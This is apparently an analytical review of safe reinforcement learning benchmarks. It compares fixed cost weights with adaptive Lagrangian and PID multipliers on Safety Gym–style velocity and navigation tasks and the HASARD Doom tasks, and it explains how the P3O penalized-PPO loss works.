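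Button's frontier is nearly straight. A perfectly straight frontier would leave no workable fixed weight, but Button's λ-profile changes more gradually. Its λ* rises from 4.33 to 7.95 as the limit tightens from 25 to 10, so over that range a 1% increase in the weight cuts cost by about 1.5%. If return is roughly proportional to cost, keeping 90% of the return at a limit of 25 means keeping cost above 22.5. The workable range of weights would then span only about 7%, or a third of one step in the sweep.

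The same calculation for Circle gives a similar result despite the bend. Its λ* rises only from 0.8 to 1.07 between the two limits, so each 1% increase in the weight cuts cost by about 3%. If return is flat between costs of 20 and 25 and proportional to cost below 20, an agent keeps at least 90% of its return until cost falls below 18, which allows the weight to rise by about 11%. Both estimates would be wider if a safe policy could earn a substantial return at zero cost. They also assume that the published crossings are accurate, which the agents that Spoor and colleagues retrained at those weights give reason to doubt.

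Hopper has the most awkward frontier. It is steep up to a cost of about 25, flatter from 25 to 300, and steep again above 300. The bend at 25 should favor fixed weights, because an ideal learner would stop near that cost under a wide range of weights. But the second steep stretch means that, as the weight falls, the learner would eventually switch from a cautious gait to a very fast, high-cost one without stopping at a cost of 200 or 300 on the way. A wide range of fixed weights would therefore work for a limit of 25, but none would use most of a limit of 300 without exceeding it.

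The measured frontier does include points inside that dent. They could come from incomplete training, the changing raw weight, or averaging across seeds. If half the seeds end with a cost of 25 and half with a cost of 500, the plotted point has a cost near 260, even though no agent ended up there.

Spoor and colleagues point out that a steep frontier does not necessarily mean a hard task. The slope measures how much return the limit takes away, and an agent may learn the remaining behavior easily. Slopes are also generally steeper on the velocity tasks than on the navigation tasks because returns on the velocity tasks run into the thousands.

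### How far the best weight moves

The legends of the training curves give λ* for every task and limit.

| Task | λ* at limit 25 | λ* at second limit | Ratio of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 0.80 | 1.07 (limit 10) | 1.3 |
| Goal | 2.31 | 4.67 (limit 10) | 2.0 |
| Button | 4.33 | 7.95 (limit 10) | 1.8 |
| Push | 0.73 | 2.24 (limit 10) | 3.1 |
| Hopper | 1.11 | 0.07 (limit 400) | 16 |
| Walker2d | 1.19 | 0.53 (limit 400) | 2.2 |
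| HalfCheetah | 1.70 | 0.79 (limit 400) | 2.2 |
| Ant | 1.28 | 0.61 (limit 400) | 2.1 |

At a limit of 25, λ* varies from 0.73 on Push to 4.33 on Button, a factor of almost six, even after normalization removes differences in units. The navigation tasks account for that spread. The four velocity tasks have similar rewards and costs, and their λ* values stay between 1.11 and 1.70.

A task's difficulty is a poor guide to its weight. In the first version of their paper, Spoor and colleagues noted that λ* rises with complexity from Circle to Goal to Button, then drops on Push, which they consider the most complex of the four. A designer who extrapolated from the first three tasks would have set the weight for Push at least six times too high.

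On Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Ant, roughly doubling the weight cuts cost from 400 to 25. If the decline is even on a logarithmic scale, each 21% step in the sweep about halves the cost. Hopper needs a sixteenfold increase for the same reduction, but its λ* of 0.07 lies below the lowest weight in the sweep, so that value must have been extrapolated and is less reliable than the others.

### Hindsight against adaptation

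The comparison with adaptive multipliers gives the fixed weight a large advantage. Spoor and colleagues chose each λ* after 250 runs on the same task, separately for each limit. The gradient update used one step size (0.035) and one starting value (1) for all 16 combinations of task and limit, and the PID update also used a single configuration.

Even so, the average cost at λ* exceeded the limit in 7 of the 16 settings, compared with 4 for gradient updates and 7 for PID updates. The velocity tasks accounted for 3 of the failures at λ*, 1 with gradient updates and 3 with PID updates. The table gives their average returns, followed by average costs with the reported spread.

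| Task and limit | Fixed λ*: return; cost | Gradient: return; cost | PID: return; cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, 25 | 1,292; 6.3 ± 6.3 | 1,683; 24.5 ± 6.2 | 1,444; 26.6 ± 15.7 |
| Hopper, 400 | 1,980; 428.9 ± 198.8 | 1,683; 357.8 ± 35.0 | 1,713; 347.5 ± 45.0 |
| Walker2d, 25 | 2,669; 3.0 ± 3.8 | 3,128; 22.6 ± 5.6 | 3,132; 29.8 ± 12.7 |
| Walker2d, 400 | 4,334; 410.2 ± 318.6 | 3,400; 381.7 ± 59.0 | 4,089; 417.8 ± 25.4 |
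| HalfCheetah, 25 | 2,862; 4.8 ± 3.0 | 2,746; 22.3 ± 15.1 | 2,965; 16.8 ± 28.3 |
| HalfCheetah, 400 | 4,089; 283.8 ± 427.6 | 2,940; 315.4 ± 190.7 | 3,366; 387.0 ± 62.4 |
| Ant, 25 | −2,602; 0.5 ± 1.0 | 3,387; 27.8 ± 5.0 | 3,332; 18.6 ± 7.6 |
| Ant, 400 | 4,023; 506.3 ± 295.6 | 2,727; 323.5 ± 162.7 | 2,204; 376.7 ± 132.1 |

Many of the excesses are small. If the spread is the standard deviation over ten seeds, the standard error of each average is about a third of it. Of the seven excesses in the table, only PID's 417.8 on Walker2d is more than two standard errors above the limit. Another ten seeds could easily change several of these failures to passes and some passes to failures, so counting violations is a weak way to rank the three methods.

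At a limit of 25, all four fixed weights left at least three quarters of the permitted cost unused. As a result, Hopper lost 23% of the best compliant return in the table, Walker2d lost 15%, HalfCheetah lost only 3%, and Ant lost all of it. The gradient update came within 3 units of the limit on all four robots without any search over weights.

At the loose limit of 400, the fixed weight earned the highest return on every robot, but its average cost exceeded the limit on three of the four. Spoor and colleagues choose the method with the highest return among those whose average cost is within the limit. By that rule, the gradient update wins four of these eight comparisons, PID wins three and the fixed weight wins one. The spread of wins across both limits supports their conclusion that no method is consistently best.

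On Hopper, raising the cost limit from 25 to 400 increased the gradient update's average cost from 24.5 to 357.8 but its return by less than one point. That agrees with the flat middle stretch of the measured frontier. An adaptive multiplier steers the cost towards whatever limit the designer sets, even if the higher cost doesn't improve the return.

On the Goal navigation task, all three methods exceeded the cost limit of 25. Ji and colleagues also found PPO-Lagrangian and the PID variant over the limit there, by 50% and 5%, but four of the other six constrained algorithms they tested met it. Their results differ from those of Spoor and colleagues on the Walker2d and Ant velocity tasks. Ji and colleagues' PPO-Lagrangian used only about a fifth of the permitted cost on these tasks, while the gradient update in Spoor and colleagues' later work used almost all of it or slightly exceeded it.

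### Runs hidden behind an average

The fixed weight's only win in the table is on HalfCheetah at a limit of 400, and it may be the least safe result there. The average cost of 283.8 is well within the limit, but the spread is 427.6. Since cost cannot be negative, a spread that much larger than the average means a few runs must have had very high costs.

The published figures are consistent with a mixture of two groups of seeds. Suppose seven of the ten seeds ended with a cost of about 4 and a return of about 2,800, and the other three with a cost of about 937 and a return of about 7,100. The average cost would be 284 with a standard deviation of 428, and the average return 4,090 with a standard deviation of 1,970, all almost exactly as reported. Both groups are plausible. The low-cost group resembles the agents trained at HalfCheetah's heavier weight of 1.70, which had a cost of 4.8 and a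 return of 2,862. The high-cost group resembles ordinary PPO, which had a cost of about 919 according to Ji and colleagues.

Other mixtures might fit as well, and only the individual runs could show which is right. But if this one is roughly right, no agent had a cost near 400. At a weight of 0.79, the random seed would have determined which of two very different policies an agent learned, much as on a straight frontier. A designer who trained one agent at this weight would have had a 30% chance of a cost more than twice the limit, even though the average cost is within the limit and the weight ranks first in the table.

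The split is less clear for the other robots. On Walker2d at a limit of 400, the spread would be about 450 if every agent's cost were near either zero or that of unconstrained PPO. The reported spread is 319, so some agents probably settled in between. Adaptive updates narrowed the spread in all four velocity settings at that limit. On Hopper, gradient updates reduced it from 199 to 35. Unlike a constant weight, adaptive updates can correct a run that drifts towards either extreme.

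Ant at a limit of 25 fails in the other direction, with an average cost of only 0.5 but an average return of −2,602. The spread in return is 6,697, so some agents must have ended very far below zero. An ant that did nothing useful or harmful would presumably have done better. With PID updates, the same robot earned about 3,300 at an average cost of 18.6, still within the limit.

By contrast, fixed multipliers did better than one that reacts to cost in a smaller experiment with an ant, reported in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026). The reactive multiplier reached a return of 2,715 during training, but the final policy, run without exploratory noise, had a return of −628 and an average cost of 6.1 over the worst 10% of episodes. Three seeds with a fixed multiplier averaged a return of 2,656 and a cost of 0.9 over the worst 10%. The reactive run had only one seed, and the paper does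 not conclude that fixed multipliers are generally better. The result still weakens the case that constant weights in themselves caused the ant's collapse in the larger study.

Spoor and colleagues regard the variance across seeds as a sign that results are highly sensitive to λ. But the spread among runs with the same weight measures how much the outcome depends on chance, and it could be just as large on a task where changing the weight made no difference. High variance and high sensitivity do occur together near a threshold, where chance decides which side a run lands on, and HalfCheetah at 0.79 may be such a case.

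The spread also means that an average cost within the limit doesn't ensure that individual runs stay within it. Gradient updates on Hopper averaged 24.5 under a limit of 25, so almost half the seeds exceeded the limit if costs are roughly symmetrical around that average. Spoor and colleagues raise the possibility of training against a stricter limit than the actual one. If costs are normally distributed with a spread of 6.2, aiming for about 15 would keep roughly 95% of runs below 25. On Hopper, that margin falls on the steepest part of the frontier, where lowering cost by one unit reduces return the most.

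### Smoothing as an explanation

Agents retrained with a λ* chosen to produce a cost of 25 averaged 4.75 ± 3.93 on Circle. The cost was also below 7 on the four velocity tasks, making five of the eight tasks in total. Spoor and colleagues smoothed the curves before reading off the weights, and they attribute small departures from the measured frontier to this smoothing. They give the same explanation for one task on which the fixed-weight result was far from the frontier.

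The direction of the error supports the explanation that smoothing caused it. When a cost curve drops from several hundred to nearly zero and then flattens, smoothing averages points near the foot of the drop with neighbors that include much higher values. The smoothed curve therefore sits above the true one there, crosses the cost limit of 25 at a heavier weight, and gives a λ* that is too strict. The curve crosses 400 about halfway down the drop, where the higher and lower neighbors roughly cancel out. The retrained agents' costs match this pattern, falling far below the target at a limit of 25 and on both sides of it at a limit of 400.

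Smoothing affects which weight is chosen but not how agents trained at that weight differ from one another, so it does not explain the spread on HalfCheetah. Normalization could also explain the very low costs at the strict limit on the velocity tasks, where every λ* exceeds 1, if it makes agents trained above λ = 1 keep reducing cost well below the limit. This explanation fits Circle less well, since λ* there is 0.8.

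Either way, the fixed weight is not easy to choose. Smoothing can shift a crossing far enough to leave 80% of the cost allowance unused only if the true curve is very steep there. If even 250 runs and a fitted curve did not locate the weight for a limit of 25, a designer with a handful of trial runs would need luck. But if smoothing did shift the crossing, a slightly lower λ* might have matched the adaptive methods on Walker2d or Ant, so the table probably understates what the best fixed weight can do.

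### Bounds on the workable range

The retrained agents bound the workable range for some tasks, though Spoor and colleagues do not report a range in the sense used here. On Walker2d with a cost limit of 25, a weight of 0.53 is far too low, with a cost of 410, and a weight of 1.19 is too high, because it keeps only 85% of the best compliant return. If cost and return both fall as the weight rises, as they do on the smoothed profile, any workable weights must lie between these two, and the highest is less than 2.3 times the lowest.

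The bound for Ant is similar. At a weight of 0.61 the cost is 506, and at 1.28 the return is negative. These weights differ by a factor of 2.1. Only four of the 25 weights in the sweep fall inside either interval. The actual ranges of workable weights could be much narrower, or there could be no workable weight at all. The Walker2d bound also depends on the 90% convention, since a weight of 1.19 would qualify under an 80% rule.

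On Hopper, the failing weights are 0.07 and 1.11, sixteen times apart. The bend at 25 suggests that a broad range of weights works, but these two failures are equally compatible with a narrow range. On HalfCheetah with a limit of 25, 0.79 is too light, while 1.70 works and gives 97% of the best compliant return. These two points don't show how much heavier the weight could become before return fell below 90%. With a limit of 400, 0.79 works on average, though perhaps in none of the ten runs, and 1.70 keeps only 70% of the return.

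These bounds are tighter than any from the earlier experiments. In the 2017 ant experiment, the weight that was too high was five times the one that was too low, and most of the gaps for the six robots tested in 2018 were orders of magnitude larger. But the new bounds apply to normalized weights. A designer who subtracts a raw penalty can't reuse the interval from 0.53 to 1.19, because the equivalent raw weight changes with β during training.

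Coarse grids remain common. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) swept eight fixed multipliers from 0.3 to 1,000, each about three times the one before, for agents that adapt from a record of earlier episodes. For each environment, the experimenters wanted the largest multiplier up to which return stayed above 75% of its level without a penalty. On CarGoal, no multiplier qualified, so they used 0.3, which came closest. The grid spanned a factor of more than 3,000 but started too high. The criterion depends only on return, so an agent trained with a qualifying multiplier could still exceed a cost limit. Even so, the CarGoal result shows that a very wide search can miss the suitable range when the scale of the weight is unknown.

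### Other algorithms and other limits

All 2,480 runs used PPO, and Spoor and colleagues name the reliance on one algorithm as a limitation. In a preliminary comparison on Circle, they trained soft actor-critic (SAC), which reuses old experience that PPO discards, at 15 fixed weights over the same range, with five seeds each. SAC's frontier had a different shape from PPO's and a less favorable trade-off between return and cost. The workable weights for a task can therefore depend on the learning algorithm, even with normalized gradients. Five seeds per weight on one task are too few to estimate the size of the difference.

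The PID results have an even narrower basis because Spoor and colleagues used only one configuration. They set the derivative term to zero, so the controller responded to the size of the violation and its accumulated total but not to its rate of change. They describe this as the most common choice in practice. PID's seven excesses apply to that configuration, and other settings could do better or worse.

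They mainly recommend evaluating every method at several cost limits, because a single limit tests only one point on the frontier. For each task, they propose at least one limit on a steep part of the frontier and one on a flatter part. To show roughly how strict each limit is, the last column below adds the cost that Ji and colleagues measured for ordinary PPO, converted from multiples of 25.

| Task | Recommended limits | Cost of ordinary PPO |
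|---|---|---|
| Circle | 20; 150 | 203 |
| Goal | 15; 40 | 48 |
| Button | 50; 150 | 152 |
| Push | 10; 50 | 58 |
| Hopper | 5; 200; 400 | 550 |
| Walker2d | 5; 400 | 903 |
| HalfCheetah | 5; 400 | 919 |
| Ant | 5; 400 | 958 |

The list of recommended limits does not include the usual 25. Of the 17 limits it does include, this study tests only Push at 10 and the four velocity limits of 400. The strict velocity limit of 5 would be a demanding test to add, since the fixed weights chosen for a limit of 25 already produced costs near 5 and lost a good deal of return on three of the four robots.

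Some of the looser limits may be too easy to test a penalty. On Button, ordinary PPO exceeds the cost limit of 150 by only about 1%, so a penalty weight near zero might be enough to meet it. The two training setups differ, and PPO's cost could be higher in the newer one. Even so, meeting a limit this loose is weak evidence for a method's penalty unless the method also meets the strict limit with the same settings.

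## Cost as negative reward in the HASARD vision tasks

Unlike the 25-weight sweep, which used normalized weights, Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy (2025) tested raw weights in *HASARD*, a set of six tasks built on the video game Doom, each with three difficulty levels. The agent sees a small, first-person color image of the game and has to learn from the pixels what is dangerous.

HASARD's PPOCost baseline is PPO trained on the reward minus the cost. HASARD sets the cost multiplier, the λ in J_R − λJ_C, to 1.0 in all 18 settings and calls this value arbitrary. It compares PPOCost with ordinary PPO; PPO-Lagrangian (PPOLag); PPOPID, a feedback-control variant of PPOLag; P3O, which penalizes only cost above the budget; and PPOSauté, which adds the remaining budget to the agent's observations. Each run lasted 500 million steps, and each result is an average over five seeds.

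| Task | Reward | Cost | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armament Burden | 0.1 to 1 per weapon delivered | carrying more than the weight limit | 50 |
| Volcanic Venture | 1 per item collected | health lost on lava, 1 per step | 50 |
| Precipice Plunge | 0.05 per unit of descent | health lost in falls | 50 |
| Remedy Rush | 1, 3 or 6 per health item | 1 per harmful item collected | 5 |
| Collateral Damage | 1 per enemy killed | 1 per neutral unit killed | 5 |
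| Detonator's Dilemma | 1 per barrel exploded | 1 per neutral unit killed, plus 0.04 per health point lost | 5 |

HASARD calls the cost limit d the "budget." At a scale of 1.0, the cost penalty offsets a different amount of reward in each task. In Remedy Rush, one harmful item cancels out the reward from the smallest health item, while in Precipice Plunge, one lost health point cancels out the reward from 20 units of descent.

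### One scale in eighteen settings

The table gives the return followed by the cost, with the difficulty level after the name of the task.

| Setting | PPO | PPOCost | PPOLag | PPOPID | P3O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armament 1 | 9.68; 109.30 | 5.47; 3.67 | 7.51; 52.41 | 8.99; 49.79 | 8.60; 40.72 |
| Armament 2 | 4.24; 99.59 | 7.59; 6.20 | 4.50; 53.50 | 5.50; 50.30 | 5.33; 39.82 |
| Armament 3 | 1.99; 118.22 | 0.04; 0.05 | 2.03; 31.89 | 2.78; 33.89 | 2.61; 29.94 |
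| Volcanic 1 | 51.64; 172.93 | 30.73; 5.44 | 42.40; 52.00 | 45.23; 50.53 | 43.55; 46.10 |
| Volcanic 2 | 38.31; 186.44 | 21.10; 3.93 | 26.11; 53.10 | 33.52; 50.38 | 32.38; 45.89 |
| Volcanic 3 | 42.20; 347.77 | 10.61; 14.76 | 22.77; 52.54 | 25.80; 49.02 | 24.93; 49.84 |
| Precipice 1 | 243.42; 475.62 | 237.72; 0.69 | 147.24; 44.96 | 231.53; 43.91 | 242.53; 176.41 |
| Precipice 2 | 324.69; 608.07 | 162.01; 61.19 | 105.01; 52.39 | 162.16; 50.77 | 247.05; 178.56 |
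| Precipice 3 | 487.17; 894.22 | 15.39; 6.64 | 23.87; 34.98 | 54.02; 49.57 | 269.14; 428.72 |
| Remedy 1 | 50.78; 52.44 | 28.21; 6.75 | 36.37; 5.25 | 38.19; 4.90 | 37.90; 4.78 |
| Remedy 2 | 61.94; 62.22 | 0.01; 0.03 | 28.75; 5.72 | 32.92; 5.15 | 31.91; 4.85 |
| Remedy 3 | 53.16; 68.27 | 0.01; 0.02 | 8.02; 9.74 | 13.51; 5.14 | 14.29; 4.19 |
| Collateral 1 | 78.61; 41.06 | 68.71; 24.04 | 29.09; 5.61 | 43.27; 5.03 | 46.52; 5.97 |
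| Collateral 2 | 53.58; 61.13 | 21.86; 8.19 | 18.87; 5.61 | 27.23; 5.12 | 27.41; 5.12 |
| Collateral 3 | 34.86; 84.44 | 3.93; 1.35 | 12.22; 5.29 | 14.51; 4.97 | 13.57; 4.12 |
| Detonator 1 | 29.67; 14.28 | 27.60; 8.45 | 21.49; 5.62 | 26.51; 5.25 | 29.62; 6.59 |
| Detonator 2 | 40.09; 19.63 | 40.37; 15.56 | 19.57; 5.34 | 20.84; 4.92 | 25.48; 6.97 |
| Detonator 3 | 49.36; 23.72 | 49.95; 19.79 | 19.27; 5.26 | 20.49; 4.87 | 26.73; 7.49 |

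With no tolerance for exceeding the budget, PPOCost complies in 11 of the 18 settings, more than any other method. P3O complies in 10, PPOPID in 9, PPOSauté in 7 and PPOLag in 3. PPOPID never exceeds the budget by more than 5%, so with a 10% tolerance it complies in all 18, while PPOCost still complies in 11. PPOCost also has a low return in many of the settings where it complies. It reaches at least 90% of the best compliant return in only two settings, Precipice Plunge at Level 1 and Armament Burden at Level 2.

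P3O stays within budget at every level of Armament Burden, Volcanic Venture and Remedy Rush, but exceeds it at every level of Precipice Plunge, by a factor of 3.5 to 8.6. PPOLag usually ends slightly above the budget, and its return is lower than PPOPID's in all 18 settings.

### Too light in one task, too heavy in another

In Detonator's Dilemma, the agent shoots explosive barrels while neutral creatures wander among them. PPOCost's cost rises from 8.45 at Level 1 to 15.56 at Level 2 and 19.79 at Level 3, almost four times the budget. In Remedy Rush, where the agent must collect health items and avoid harmful ones, PPOCost slightly exceeds the budget at Level 1 and then stops collecting anything. Its return at Level 3 is 0.01, compared with 14.29 for P3O, which also stays within budget.

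These failures have different causes. At Level 3 of Detonator's Dilemma, PPOCost's policy scores 49.95 − 19.79 = 30.16 on its training objective (ignoring discounting), while PPOPID's compliant policy scores only 15.62 on the same objective. PPOCost failed here because the cost scale was too low, not because it optimized poorly. The scale would have to be about 2 before PPOPID's policy scored higher.

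At Level 3 of Remedy Rush, with a cost scale of 1.0, PPOCost's policy scores −0.01, while P3O's would score 10.10. P3O's policy would score higher than doing nothing at any scale below 3.4, so the penalty was light enough to make a good policy worthwhile, but PPOCost never found one.

The likely reason is that the penalty is too large too early in training, as Tessler and colleagues proposed for their robots. PPO's Level 3 policy collects plenty of health items but even more harmful ones, so it would score about −15 with the penalty. An agent that can't yet tell the items apart does better by standing still. PPOLag's multiplier starts at zero, which gives the agent time to learn the task before the penalty grows. Tomilin and colleagues also mapped where PPOPID's agent went in Remedy Rush during training. It first learned a risky strategy with high rewards, then restricted its movements, and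 only later combined high rewards with low cost.

A separate experiment supports this explanation, though it used PPOPID and nobody tried the same curriculum with PPOCost. Agents that trained for 100 million steps on each level in turn reached a return of 18.82 at Level 3 of Remedy Rush, compared with 6.65 for agents that spent all 300 million steps on Level 3. Both groups stayed within budget.

PPO's return divided by its cost is the penalty scale at which its unconstrained behavior would earn zero net reward, which gives a rough idea of how much the appropriate scale varies. This ratio runs from 0.02 for Level 3 of Armament Burden to 2.08 for Level 3 of Detonator's Dilemma, more than a hundredfold difference. It is above 1 in four settings, and PPOCost exceeds the cost budget in all four.

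The ratio can also change a lot within one task. In Collateral Damage, the agent fires rockets at enemies standing among neutral units. Higher levels have fewer enemies and more neutral units, which are easier to kill, and the ratio falls from 1.91 at Level 1 to 0.88 at Level 2 and 0.41 at Level 3. PPOCost's cost is almost five times the budget at Level 1. At Level 3, its cost is only 27% of the budget, and its return is 27% of PPOPID's. A scale tuned on Level 1 would have to be tuned again for Level 3.

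### Four scales at Level 1

Tomilin and colleagues also trained PPOCost with scales of 0.1, 0.5, 1.0 and 2.0 on Level 1 of every task. These are the published returns and costs.

| Task (budget) | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armament Burden (50) | 16.40; 9.09 | 3.86; 1.64 | 0.13; 0.10 | 0.00; 0.04 |
| Volcanic Venture (50) | 128.61; 92.23 | 42.30; 19.13 | 25.93; 6.00 | 17.64; 2.12 |
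| Precipice Plunge (50) | 609.65; 408.35 | 441.61; 399.14 | 196.93; 2.29 | 203.46; 1.20 |
| Remedy Rush (5) | 94.94; 50.49 | 57.04; 23.06 | 18.30; 6.03 | 0.00; 0.03 |
| Collateral Damage (5) | 109.61; 41.34 | 86.67; 33.23 | 64.79; 24.60 | 30.41; 8.55 |
| Detonator's Dilemma (5) | 35.27; 13.25 | 27.93; 10.28 | 18.39; 6.37 | 0.57; 0.20 |

Some of these returns are almost certainly wrong. In Precipice Plunge, the agent earns reward only by descending a cave. At Level 1, PPO, P3O and a human player all reached about 243, so a return of 609.65 would require a cave two and a half times as deep.

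The cause is probably a reporting error. Tomilin and colleagues report returns before the cost deduction, so their software may have had to add the deducted cost back. If it added back the full cost at every scale, it overstated the return by 90% of the cost at a scale of 0.1 and by 50% at 0.5, and understated it by 100% of the cost at 2.0. Correcting for this gives returns of 242.1 and 242.0 at the two lowest scales in Precipice Plunge, just under the apparent ceiling. It also moves all six returns at 0.1 from above PPO's to below. The correction is an inference from the numbers, but it doesn't change the costs or the returns at a scale of 1.0.

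The next table lists the scales that meet each budget and their corrected returns, alongside the best compliant return from the main experiment. No method strictly met the budget at Level 1 of Collateral Damage or Detonator's Dilemma, so for those two the table uses the return of PPOPID, which came within 5% of the budget.

| Task | Scales within budget | Corrected return | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
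| Armament Burden | 0.1, 0.5, 1.0, 2.0 | 8.2, 3.0, 0.1, 0.0 | 8.99 |
| Volcanic Venture | 0.5, 1.0, 2.0 | 32.7, 25.9, 19.8 | 43.55 |
| Precipice Plunge | 1.0, 2.0 | 196.9, 204.7 | 237.72 |
| Remedy Rush | 2.0 | 0.0 | 38.19 |
| Collateral Damage | none | – | 43.27 |
| Detonator's Dilemma | 2.0 | 0.8 | 26.51 |

Only one entry, the scale of 0.1 in Armament Burden, reaches 90% of the comparison return, at 91%. In Volcanic Venture, a scale of 0.5 keeps 97% of the return as published but only 75% after correction, so whether it reaches 90% depends on the correction. A scale of 2.0 meets five of the six budgets, more than any other scale, but leaves almost no return in three of those five tasks.

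The sweep's runs at a scale of 1.0 repeat the main experiment's setting, and the different results show how unreliable a single average can be. The average return in Armament Burden was 5.47 in the main experiment and 0.13 in the sweep, and in Detonator's Dilemma it was 27.60 and 18.39. In Precipice Plunge, a scale of 1.0 kept 83% of the best return in the sweep but produced that best return in the main experiment. Tomilin and colleagues do not explain the differences.

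Precipice Plunge also has a sudden jump. Its cost barely changes between scales of 0.1 and 0.5, then drops from 399 to 2 at a scale of 1.0. The game's rules explain most of this. A fall of h units earns 0.05h and, beyond 96 units, costs 0.1(h − 96) in health. Subtracting the cost with scale λ leaves

0.05h − 0.1λ(h − 96) = (0.05 − 0.1λ)h + 9.6λ.

With λ below 0.5, a longer fall always scores higher. At 0.5, every damaging fall scores 4.8, and above 0.5 a long enough fall scores less than staying put. The agent could instead earn the same reward without damage by walking down a winding staircase with steps of 24 units. With λ at 0.5, the staircase policy would score about 196, and the policy that PPOCost learned would score about 42. The agents seem to have looked for the stairs only once jumping scored less than staying put. Doubling λ from 1.0 to 2.0 changes little, so there may be a plateau,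 though two values are not much evidence.

### Can a fixed scale satisfy a budget?

PPOCost met the safety budget in 11 of the 24 combinations in Tomilin and colleagues' sweep, covering five of the six tasks. As they point out, it also had the highest return of any compliant method at Level 1 of Precipice Plunge and Level 2 of Armament Burden. They conclude that PPOCost can find many trade-offs with enough manual tuning but "cannot satisfy a given safety budget". Taken literally, the second claim contradicts their results.

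Armament Burden is unusual because safety and reward partly align. An overloaded agent moves more slowly, so a penalty for carrying too much can also lead it to deliver more weapons. At Level 2, PPOCost earned a reward of 7.59, compared with 4.24 for PPO. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a later method, PPO-SDLA, earned 19.46 at Level 1 with a cost of 12.80, about a quarter of the budget. That reward is more than twice the 8.2 that PPOCost earned at a scale of 0.1.

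The conclusion is right in the narrower sense that PPOCost, like any fixed weight, does not adjust to the budget. When Tomilin and colleagues halved the budgets or raised them by half, PPOLag's cost tracked the new budgets without a new search. PPOCost would have needed a new scale each time, and a grid of four values is little help in finding one. In Remedy Rush, the cost is 6.03 at a scale of 1.0 and 0.03 at 2.0, so a scale that meets the budget of 5 with a good return could lie anywhere between them, or might not exist. Collateral Damage needs a scale above 2.0, the highest value tried.

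The results are similar in a second benchmark, *CRAX*, which tests PPOCost among other baselines in eight environments, with ten seeds and a cost limit of 25. PPOCost was safe in 50% of cases overall and PPOPID in 79%, but each achieved the highest safe return only once.

Adaptive multipliers have trouble here too. They handled changes in the budget easily, but not changes in the learner or its controls. When Tomilin and colleagues replaced PPO with TRPO, both Lagrangian variants had costs of about 300 in Precipice Plunge, six times the budget. Switching PPOLag from simplified to full Doom controls raised its cost there from 44.96 to 76.41.

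### When a violation has immediate consequences

HASARD also has variants with a budget of zero, in which a violation either ends the episode or undoes much of the agent's progress. Touching lava in Volcanic Venture kills the agent, and exceeding the weight limit in Armament Burden makes it drop every weapon. Tomilin and colleagues call these hard constraints, but the variants change the environment rather than the weight on the cost. An agent can still break the rule, and it then loses the reward it could have earned afterwards.

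That loss can deter even an agent trained without a cost penalty. In Armament Burden, ordinary PPO learned to leave heavy weapons alone because picking them up made it lose everything it was carrying. The Level 1 results are below, again as return and cost.

| Task | PPO | PPOCost | PPOLag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armament Burden | 13.97; 0.70 | 5.19; 0.03 | 0.01; 0.00 |
| Volcanic Venture | 15.47; 1410 | 0.65; 15.83 | 1.15; 12.49 |
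| Precipice Plunge | 38.40; 10.00 | 37.00; 10.00 | 194.4; 0.65 |
| Remedy Rush | 18.09; 8.28 | 0.01; 0.21 | 0.01; 0.19 |
| Collateral Damage | 10.12; 9.40 | 0.47; 0.55 | 0.15; 0.54 |
| Detonator's Dilemma | 3.73; 12.52 | 0.67; 0.87 | 0.03; 0.13 |

PPOCost earned almost no reward in four tasks and PPOLag in five, mostly because they learned to do nothing. Tomilin and colleagues attribute this to how harshly exploration is punished, since an agent that loses everything at its first mistake has little chance to learn from it. They suggest gradually lowering the budget to zero during training but did not test the idea.

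In Precipice Plunge, the harsher rule made PPOCost less safe. In the ordinary version, jumping to the bottom incurs a cost of about 475, and PPOCost learned to take the stairs with a cost scale of 1.0. The hard version ends the episode at the first damaging fall, which limits the cost to 10. The agent collects a reward of 37 on the way down, which outweighs that cost, so PPOCost jumps.

PPOLag did learn to descend in that variant, but its average cost of 0.65 seems inconsistent with Tomilin and colleagues' statement that it reaches the bottom without a single fall. If each fatal fall adds a cost of 10, as the results for PPO and PPOCost imply, about one episode in 15 still ended in a fatal fall. The only entry with a cost of 0.00 is PPOLag's in Armament Burden, where its return was 0.01.

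## Penalized PPO with one coefficient for all tasks

In theory, the hinge coefficient in P3O can be too low but not too high, whereas a fixed weight can be either. Zhang and colleagues used κ = 20 on every task they tested and described the coefficient as easy to tune and insensitive to the task and the cost limit. They support this with two theorems, which don't cover the full algorithm, and with experiments on five tasks.

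### How one update works

Like PPO, P3O alternates between running the current policy for a batch of episodes and using that batch to improve the policy. For each action in the batch, it estimates two advantages. The reward advantage A_R is how much more future reward the action brings than the policy gets on average from the same state. The cost advantage A_C is the same difference for cost.

An update changes how likely the policy is to take each action. Let r be an action's new probability divided by its old one, and let clip(r) be r confined to the range from 0.8 to 1.2. P3O minimizes the loss

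L = L_R + κ·max(0, L_C), where

L_R = − average of min(r·A_R, clip(r)·A_R),

L_C = average of max(r·A_C, clip(r)·A_C) + (1 − γ)(J_C − d).

L_R is the ordinary PPO loss. If an action has a reward advantage of 2, making it 20% more likely improves its term by 0.4, but making it 30% more likely improves it no further. The clipping therefore removes the incentive to change the policy drastically based on one batch. L_C clips in the opposite direction. If an action has a cost advantage of 2, making it less likely reduces the loss until r reaches 0.8, while making it more likely keeps increasing the loss.

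The offset (1 − γ)(J_C − d) makes the update depend on how far the current policy is from the limit. The discount factor γ shrinks the weight of future events by 1% per step when γ = 0.99. Changing the policy changes its total discounted cost by 1/(1 − γ) times the average cost advantage of the new actions, so with this γ, one unit of total cost corresponds to 0.01 in L_C.

If the limit is 50 and the current cost is 60, the offset is 0.1. The average cost advantage starts near zero because the policy has not changed, so L_C starts at about 0.1 and the hinge is active. With κ = 20, the update gives cost 20 times the weight of reward until the average cost advantage falls to −0.1, where the predicted cost is 50. If the current cost is 40, the offset is −0.1, and cost doesn't affect the update unless the predicted cost reaches 50.

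The offset is constant within an update, so it determines whether the hinge is active but not how much weight the active hinge puts on cost. That weight is the same for a policy with a cost of 51 as for one with a cost of 500, though the hinge may switch off much sooner for the policy at 51.

In these equations J_C is a discounted total, which differs a lot from the episode cost. A robot that breaks the rule in 5% of its steps has an episode cost of 50 over 1,000 steps but a discounted cost of about 5. P3O's published episode costs settle near the limits, so the implementation presumably compares the undiscounted cost with d. If so, the factor 1 − γ is no longer an exact conversion.

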